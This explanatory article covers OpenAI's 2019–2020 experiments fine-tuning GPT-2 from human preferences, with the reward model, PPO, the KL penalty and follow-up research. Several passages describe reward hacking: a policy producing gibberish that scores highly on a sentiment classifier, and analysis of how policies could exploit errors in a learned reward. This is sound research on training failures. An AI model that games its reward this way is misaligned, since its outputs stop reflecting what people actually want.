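# OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 experiments in fine-tuning language models from human preferences

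## Learning a reward from human choices

Fine-tuning from human preferences trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People read several outputs for the same input and choose the best one. A second network learns to predict those choices, so it can score any output. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. Most researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

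Two OpenAI papers applied the method to large pretrained language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (announced 19 September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (posted 2 September 2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarization with larger models. Six of the nine researchers on the second paper had also worked on the first.

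Both teams gave AI safety as a reason for the work. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the first paper, says the aim was to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". The team had in mind debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants and a model then trains on the result. Both require a model that can discuss reasons with a person in ordinary language, whereas most earlier work on learning preferences had used video games and simulated robots. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they worried that in the longer term the mistakes of more capable systems may be subtle and dangerous. Neither paper tests debate or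 amplification, so the safety case depends on the claim that learning from choices about text is a step toward them.

### The language model as a policy

A language model works through text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each of the tokens that could come next (GPT-2 has 50,257 to choose from). The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

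$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

The model performs a task by continuing a given input $x$. In summarization, for example, $x$ is a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), the continuation $y$ is a summary, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that summary.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. A language model is already a policy, because it assigns probabilities to the next token (the action) given the text so far (the situation). Ziegler and colleagues start with two identical copies of the model. One copy, $\rho$, stays frozen as the reference model. The other, $\pi$, is the policy that training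 changes.

If somebody could write down a function $r(x, y)$ that gave every output its true worth, training would only have to raise the expected reward, meaning the average of $r$ over inputs from the task and outputs sampled from the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Nobody can write down such a function for a good summary, and so researchers had used substitutes.

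### Why imitation and word overlap are poor targets

The most common substitute was imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model trains further on human-written examples, and each step raises the probability of the words the human wrote. Stiennon and colleagues objected to using this as a target for quality. It does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also rewards the model for assigning probability to every example, including the careless ones. In their Reddit data, human summaries under 16 tokens were usually of low quality. Finally, the model predicts each word from preceding human text during training, but in use it must continue its own text, so an early mistake can leave it in a situation unlike anything in the training data. Ziegler and colleagues similarly argued that supervised training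 cannot correct mistakes that arise only when the trained model generates its own text.

The other substitute was an automatic score. The standard one for summaries is ROUGE, which counts how many of the words and short phrases in a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's summary. A computer can calculate it quickly, so several groups had used it directly as a reward.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE scores with existing crowd ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four summaries from different summarization systems and one written by a human. Across four versions of ROUGE, the rank correlation with the human ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People judged only about 40% of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE to be good. ROUGE does rank whole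 systems fairly reliably, because its errors average out over many documents. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for each summary, and ROUGE is weak at that level. Most large datasets also hold only one reference summary per article, so a good summary in different words gets little credit.

### From choices to scores

The alternative is to learn $r$ from people. In both OpenAI papers, the reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. It takes in the input and the output together. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, the network computes a number at every token, and the program keeps only the last one, which is based on the whole text.

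Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to score outputs out of ten, then switched to asking them to choose the best output. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, so their scores had to be converted before they could be compared. Many scores bunched at values such as 7 and 8, which let a lazy labeler pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing outputs. Choices avoid most of these problems, but each judgment provides less information. The 2019 team showed four outputs at a time because a labeler has to read the input anyway, and showing more options spreads that effort over more outputs.

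Suppose a labeler sees outputs $y_0$ to $y_3$ and picks number $b$. The reward model gives each output a score, and a formula turns the four scores into probabilities of being chosen: raise $e$ to each score, then divide by the total. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}\right]$$

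(The 2019 paper prints this without the minus sign. Taken literally, that version would train the reward model to get the choices wrong.)

If four outputs have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the exponentials of those scores are about 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61. These add up to 5.97, so the top output has a probability of about 46% and the bottom one about 10%. The loss is 0.79 if the labeler picks the top output and 2.29 if the labeler picks the bottom one. In the second case, the training step changes the scores more to make that choice more probable.

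In 2020 labelers compared only two summaries, $y_0$ and $y_1$. If the preferred one is $y_i$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_{1-i})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the same formula with two options instead of four. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring summary should win about 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. If they differ by 0.5, the odds are about 1.6 to 1.

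Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Each team therefore had to choose a zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that those for the reference model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of 0. Reward values are therefore not comparable between the two papers.

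### Raising the score

Once the reward model is trained, the remaining problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. Both teams used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed at OpenAI and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO samples a batch of outputs from the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. It goes over the same batch several times before sampling again.

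Repeated passes over one batch can change the policy too much. PPO therefore computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when it was sampled, and removes any benefit from moving that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score with clipping was 0.82. Without it, the average was −0.39, mostly because performance collapsed on one task.

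The expected reward comes from the value function, a network that predicts, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. The reward model gives a single score to a finished summary of several dozen tokens, and some posts are easier to summarize than others. Comparing the actual reward with the prediction removes much of that noise. In 2019 the value function shared a network with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network because updates to a shared one could damage the policy's pretrained abilities early in training.

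A third quantity, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference model gives two possible continuations 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Both papers subtract a multiple of this divergence, known as the KL penalty, from the reward. PPO's clipping limits each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change, so the KL penalty lowers the reward according to the total change from the reference model.

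### The loop, and when to collect the labels

The researchers sample several outputs for each input and send them to labelers. They train the reward model on the labelers' choices, then use PPO to train the policy against the reward model. After that, they can sample from the improved policy, collect more choices and repeat the process.

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had worked out this loop two years earlier, on tasks without language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Their reward model used the same two-way formula, which goes back to a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They compared the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts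 who will win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, an allowance missing from the losses in the two language papers. OpenAI had already made the safety argument in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing that a simple stand-in for a complex goal "can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior".

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because labelers gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward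 function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. The evidence is limited because each learning curve with real human labels comes from a single run, and the researchers judged the backflips themselves.

In a test directly relevant to the language experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using simulated labels, and the policy performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of the goal. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the labels had never covered. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy trains.

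For a language model there are three ways to schedule the labels:

- Advance labeling collects every label on the starting model's outputs, before policy training begins. Ziegler and colleagues call this "offline" data collection.
- Live labeling collects labels on the current policy's outputs while it trains, and retrains the reward model along the way. They call this "online" data collection.
- Batched labeling alternates between large rounds of labeling and rounds of training. Ziegler and colleagues recommended it for future work, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted it, though they confusingly describe it as "offline" as well.

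Ziegler and colleagues used both live and advance labeling in 2019. Live labeling is the closest to the method that had worked on Atari, but it is also the hardest to run, because people have to label fast enough to keep up with training.

Böhm and colleagues, who were working on summarization at the same time, used a simpler method. All of their ratings were of other systems' summaries and existed before training started. Their reward model was a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained text encoder from Google that they left unchanged. It needed only the article and the summary, with no human-written reference. Converting the ratings into pairwise preferences worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly. The reward model's rank correlation with human judgment reached about 0.51, well above ROUGE's.

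Böhm and colleagues then trained the same abstractive summarizer (one that writes new sentences instead of only copying them) with each reward. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The version trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the version trained on ROUGE. It was rated higher on 75% of the articles and lower on 15%, although its ROUGE scores were lower. The sample is tiny, but only the reward differed, so the result is fairly direct evidence that a higher ROUGE score does not always mean a better summary. Reinforcement learning affected only which sentences the system chose to rephrase, and a separate network, trained by imitation, rephrased them. Ziegler and colleagues let the reward shape every token, used GPT-2 as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and collected up to 60,000 comparisons for a single task.

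## A simulated labeler and the penalty for drifting from the original model

Before relying on human labels, Ziegler and colleagues tested their method on a reward they could calculate. They trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews to predict whether a review is positive, and treated its output as the true reward. The output is in log odds, so 0 means an even chance that the text is positive and 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Knowing the true reward let the team measure how much is lost by learning the reward from choices and how close PPO comes to the best possible policy, neither of which can be measured with human labels alone.

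The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that the team had already fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, it wrote 24 more. The simulated labeler always chose the continuation with the highest classifier score. The team trained some policies directly on the classifier's score and others on a reward model that had learned only from the simulated choices, with five runs of each.

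With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policies scored nearly as well as those with direct access to the reward. The reward model sometimes even sped up learning early in training, which Christiano and colleagues had also seen in their robotics and Atari work. Choices alone can therefore convey a fairly complicated reward to a language model, although this is a best case because the classifier's choices are always consistent, unlike people's.

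### The penalized reward

The policies in this experiment did not simply maximize the classifier's score. For each output, the training reward was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the score, the second term is the KL penalty and $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of divergence. If the policy has made an output $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as probable as it was under the reference model, that output loses $\beta$ points of reward.

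Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, as would an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being less predictable. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. It also helps define the story tasks, where the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

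To show what the penalty prevents, the team trained a policy on the classifier's score alone. The policy continued three unrelated story openings in the same way, with an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, which didn't prepare it to score gibberish, and the policy learned to produce gibberish that scored highly.

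The team then tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, with a target of 30 nats of entropy. The continuations became more varied, but they were still gibberish and scored just as high. The reason becomes clear when the KL divergence is split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \rho(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Penalizing the divergence therefore rewards both variety and text that the reference model considers probable. An entropy bonus rewards only variety, and varied text can still be nonsense. The samples are a demonstration, not a systematic test, but the failure is so complete that the conclusion for this reward is hard to dispute.

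### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler and colleagues did not introduce the KL penalty, and they credit two earlier papers for it. The first is by Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. They started with a recurrent network, an older type of sequence model, that had learned to predict the next note in a melody. Its tunes wandered and repeated notes too often. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, but such rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, and ordinary reinforcement learning would have overwritten what the network had learned from real music. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and maximized

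$$\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

Multiplying this by the constant $c$ gives the 2019 objective with $\beta = c$. When applied to molecules written as strings of characters, the same method also produced a higher share of chemically valid molecules than the original network. Jaques and colleagues traced the idea to KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system earns reward but is penalized for any departure from a default behavior, and cited work on it from 2007 and 2012.

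The second source, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), came out two months before the GPT-2 paper. In it, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the penalty to chatbots. They collected conversations between people and more than 40 dialog models, and calculated rewards from signs of satisfaction such as positive sentiment in a person's replies and the length of the conversation. Because the new chatbot had to learn from these stored conversations and could not test its own responses, it tended to overrate responses that the data did not cover. The penalty counteracted this by keeping it close to the kinds of responses in the data. The paper also splits the penalty into the same two parts as above, one for realistic text and one for variety.

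Ziegler and colleagues were the first of the three teams to combine the penalty with a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from people's explicit choices. They also used PPO instead of the earlier papers' variants of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible next token.

### The best possible policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a given input $x$, the best policy is

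$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The solution takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short, and Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, include a compact version. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

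$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for $r$ in the penalized objective makes the $\rho$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{opt}})$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ are the same. So $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the unique maximum.

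Suppose that there are only three possible outputs. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
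| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79, and dividing by that total gives the second row. The average reward nearly doubles, with a KL divergence of about a third of a nat, and the net value after the penalty is 1.03. Putting all the probability on the third output would raise the reward to 2 but the divergence to 1.61 nats, for a net value of 0.39. At $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty per nat is so small that the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the third output.

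In this example the KL divergence cannot exceed 1.61 nats, because even the least likely output has a probability of 20%. The divergence can be much larger for real text. If the reference model gives each token in a 24-token nonsense phrase a probability of one in a thousand, the whole phrase has a probability of $10^{-72}$, and a policy that always writes it has a divergence of about 166 nats. A modest $\beta$ is therefore enough to rule out the gibberish.

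Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with this optimum. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the best policy's reward at each level of KL divergence. After 2 million continuations, the amount used in the main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum. Much longer training largely closed the gap. The policies that the team later trained on human labels therefore probably also fell short of the optimum for their reward models.

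The comparison with the optimum works only at fairly low divergences. At 8 nats, the target in the sample-efficiency test, a typical continuation from the policy is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Finding enough such continuations by sampling from the reference model takes thousands of attempts, and at 20 nats it would take hundreds of millions. The trained policies kept gaining reward at higher divergences, but the team could no longer check them against the optimum, and the samples became less natural.

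### Aiming for a set amount of drift

The formula suggests that choosing $\beta$ settles how far the policy moves. In practice, runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. A policy that has moved further usually has a higher reward, so such runs were hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

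$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, limited to 20% in either direction. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 12, the error is 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. At 20 nats the error is capped at 0.2, so $\beta$ again rises by 2%. At 9 nats $\beta$ falls by 1%. It takes 35 increases of 2% in a row to double $\beta$.

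The controller makes runs comparable, but it doesn't measure whether the text has improved. A policy can reach its 10 nats of drift by writing better or by exploiting errors in the reward model. In 2020 the OpenAI team varied $\beta$ widely to see how far a summarizer could move from the original model before people liked its summaries less.

### When the reward has extreme errors

The penalty cannot always stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats that reward as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. It shows mathematically that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in true quality.

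A reference model might produce a certain worthless output once in 10 million attempts, and a reward model might mistakenly give that output a score of 1 million. A policy that produces it once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, would raise its average reward by about 100. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.0006 nats, because the divergence is an average and the policy has changed only one output in 10,000. At any reasonable $\beta$, the penalty would be too small to offset the added reward.

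If the errors are light-tailed, a small divergence can produce only a small increase in reward. If they are also independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit (assuming quality has no upper bound). Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case describes real reward models, using two open ones based on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, in most of the tests, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text from a chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have drifted 13.35 nats from the original model and raised the average reward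 by less than 0.03. For these reward models, the penalty therefore works well against that kind of exploit. This supports its use in 2019, though the tests cover only two models and measure the distribution of scores, which is only indirect evidence about errors.

They were more critical of the controller. They thought that if the reward's errors were heavy-tailed, aiming for a fixed divergence would probably leave true quality no higher than at the start. The policy would use the allowed divergence on rare outputs with enormous scores, and ordinary outputs could even get worse to leave more divergence for the rare ones. A reward with an upper limit avoids the problem.

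### Estimating the divergence

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled outputs, because a language model has too many possible outputs to calculate it exactly. They differ in how they estimate it and where they use the estimate. The 2019 method subtracts the log ratio from the reward. InstructGPT later also subtracted the penalty from the reward, but applied it at each token. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a variant of PPO that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, puts a different estimate directly into the loss.

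The two common estimates are

$$K_1 = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}, \qquad K_3 = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1 - \log \frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

For the optimum at $\beta = 1$ in the example above, $K_1$ is −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for the three outputs, while $K_3$ is 0.77, 0.0004 and 0.35. Both average 0.32 nats over the policy's outputs, the correct value. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less, so many programmers prefer it.

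An estimate that is right on average can still push training in the wrong direction. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimates in both positions. They used reinforcement learning to train two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, drawing fresh samples from the current policy for each update:

| Estimate | Position | Average direction of the update | Training |
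|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward (as in 2019) | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Wrong | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss (as in GRPO) | Wrong | Stable |

The difference arises because changing the policy also changes which outputs it samples, an effect that standard software ignores when the estimate is in the loss. For $K_1$, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without limiting drift. Of the two stable versions, the 2019 placement gave better results. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For the Llama model, the advantages were 16% and 4%.

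This is good evidence that the older placement was sounder, although the experiments used automatically checked answers, not human preferences. The advantage also depends on fresh samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that every sample-based estimate becomes biased when the outputs come from an older copy of the policy, which is common in large training runs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction for $K_3$ that weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Without this correction, a token can cause a very large update if it has become very unlikely under the policy but is still likely under the reference model.

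### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Several teams working this way have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to become very different from the original model, so the penalty serves no purpose.

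Two of the 2019 reasons for the penalty mostly do not apply here. A program that compares answers, unlike a reward model, remains accurate however far the policy moves. The penalty is also no longer needed to define the task, because the only goal is a correct answer. DeepSeek's experience partly supports DAPO, since the best strength of the penalty varied by subject, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better. Shah and colleagues likewise found that smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores. But when they trained on outputs from policies 5 to 20 updates old, the penalty stabilized runs that were otherwise unstable.

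The remaining reason, variety, still applies. If every correct answer earns the same reward, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the KL penalty breaks this tie. In the formula for the optimum, all correct answers have the same multiplier, so they keep their relative proportions from the reference model. If the reference model gives the only two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the best policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly calls the penalty a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum, but acknowledges that practitioners disagree about its benefits. This claim is about the optimum, and training that stops early may keep some variety without any penalty.

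### Does the penalty preserve old abilities?

Researchers often credit the penalty with another benefit, which was not among the three reasons from 2019: keeping a model from forgetting what it could do before. Some evidence points that way. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that the further a model moved from its starting point on the new task, the more it forgot. In a toy problem with images of digits, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models it accounted for 71%. (Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% in its account of the finding.)

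However, Shenfeld and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning models with no KL penalty, and those models still forgot much less than the ones trained on examples. They attribute this to reinforcement learning working on the model's own outputs. Making some of those outputs more probable and others less so tends to lead to a solution close to the original model, while supervised examples can move the model arbitrarily far from it.

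Chen and colleagues tested the penalty by running GRPO with it ($\beta = 0.05$) and without it ($\beta = 0$). They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much their performance fell on other tasks. The penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. The training method mattered far more. After training on general knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on the other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and none with GRPO. Chen and colleagues also found that divergence was not always linked to forgetting.

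Results from other settings are mixed. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports only a small change from removing the penalty. In *APO* (2025), a model for images and text learned faster without the penalty, but later got worse at reasoning while the penalized model kept improving. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) found an average loss of about 4% with GRPO and credits methods that keep a model near a reference for limiting the loss. But it compares whole training methods, so it cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of learning from the model's own outputs. Tests that add or remove only the penalty are more informative, and most suggest that it plays a minor part in preserving abilities.

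One possible reason is the direction of the divergence. The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$, which averages over the policy's current outputs. It therefore penalizes new outputs that are improbable under the reference model much more than it penalizes the loss of old ones. In the three-output example at $\beta = 0.2$, the policy almost never produces the output that the reference model produced half the time, yet $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$ is 1.55 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi)$ is 4.90. *ARMOR* (2026) found the same imbalance in real training. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$, but $\mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi)$ fell much more slowly.

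Two papers from 2026 also propose changing what the penalty protects. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* applies it only to correct responses, so that the model isn't penalized for moving away from its mistakes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the ordinary penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. With a learned reward, this worked better than using a smaller $\beta$ from the start or reducing $\beta$ on a schedule. According to the paper, a smaller $\beta$ only lets the policy move further from the original model, whereas a new reference keeps it near outputs that the reward model has already guided it to.

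## Style continuation with human labels, and the run with a reversed reward

Tests with a simulated labeler can show that the training works, but not that people will like the results. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had people judge continuations of book passages on two tasks, one calling for a happy style and the other for a descriptive style. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about six times as large as the model in the simulated test, and again fine-tuned it on BookCorpus first.

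### The two tasks

The excerpts and continuations were the same length as in the simulated test. Labelers from Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgments for machine learning, chose among four continuations of each excerpt. In the sentiment task they picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events. In the descriptiveness task they picked the most "vividly descriptive" one, counting only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. The labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so the written instructions do not fully define either task.

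During training, the controller adjusted β to hold the policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Because a continuation that breaks off mid-sentence is awkward to judge, the team showed labelers only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens, cut off at that period. In training, continuations without such a period received a fixed reward of −1.

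In one excerpt, three visitors walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The untuned model continued with "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" In a continuation from the sentiment policy, the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them." Of the nine random continuations the paper prints from each model, seven from the sentiment policy mention a smile and none from the untuned model do. Nine samples are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the policy had learned one reliable way to please the labelers and used it often.

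### What 5,000 labels achieved

To compare two models, the team took 1,024 new excerpts and showed labelers two continuations from each model. The majority of three labelers decided which model won. The table gives the win rate of the policy trained on 5,000 labels, all collected in advance:

| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
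| Policy with 20,000 advance labels | 48% | 47% |
| Policy with 5,000 live labels | 50% | 48% |

With 1,024 excerpts, chance can move a result by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the last two rows are effectively ties. Using four times as many labels improved the results only slightly, and live labeling had no clear benefit.

The team left out error bars because it could not estimate how much results vary between training runs, which it considered the largest source of uncertainty. That variation may be considerable. A descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels did badly, which the team attributed to randomness in the reinforcement learning. For sentiment, 2,500 labels were enough for a good result. The wins over the untuned model are large enough to hold even if results vary a good deal between runs, but the exact number of labels needed is much less certain.

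The 77% win over the classifier-trained policy shows that a modest number of human judgments on the actual task worked better than a ready-made score for a similar one. Both policies were rewarded for positive text, but the classifier had learned from product reviews, and some of the resulting continuations read like reviews. After an excerpt about a local politician, one continuation ends "I thought it was a great story". In another, a character announces "I love this whole room".

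To explain why so few labels were enough, Ziegler and colleagues pointed to a 2017 result by Alec Radford and others at OpenAI, in which a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. On this view, the pretrained network already represents sentiment, and the reward model only has to learn which existing features to use. That would also help explain why advance labeling did as well as live labeling. The suggestion is plausible, but the team did not test it, and the 2017 result does not cover descriptiveness, which needed about as few labels. The figure of 5,000 does not conflict with the 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices in the earlier test, because the goal there was to match a policy with direct access to the true reward, which is a stricter standard than beating the untuned model.

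Such a small number of labels is not enough for every task. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an independent attempt to use OpenAI's released code on music and poetry between November 2019 and January 2020. After about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of training and sampling, the tuned model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The experimenter attributed this mainly to having too few ratings. The punctuation rule also caused delays. The music was in a text notation that rarely uses periods, so every piece received a reward of −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from.

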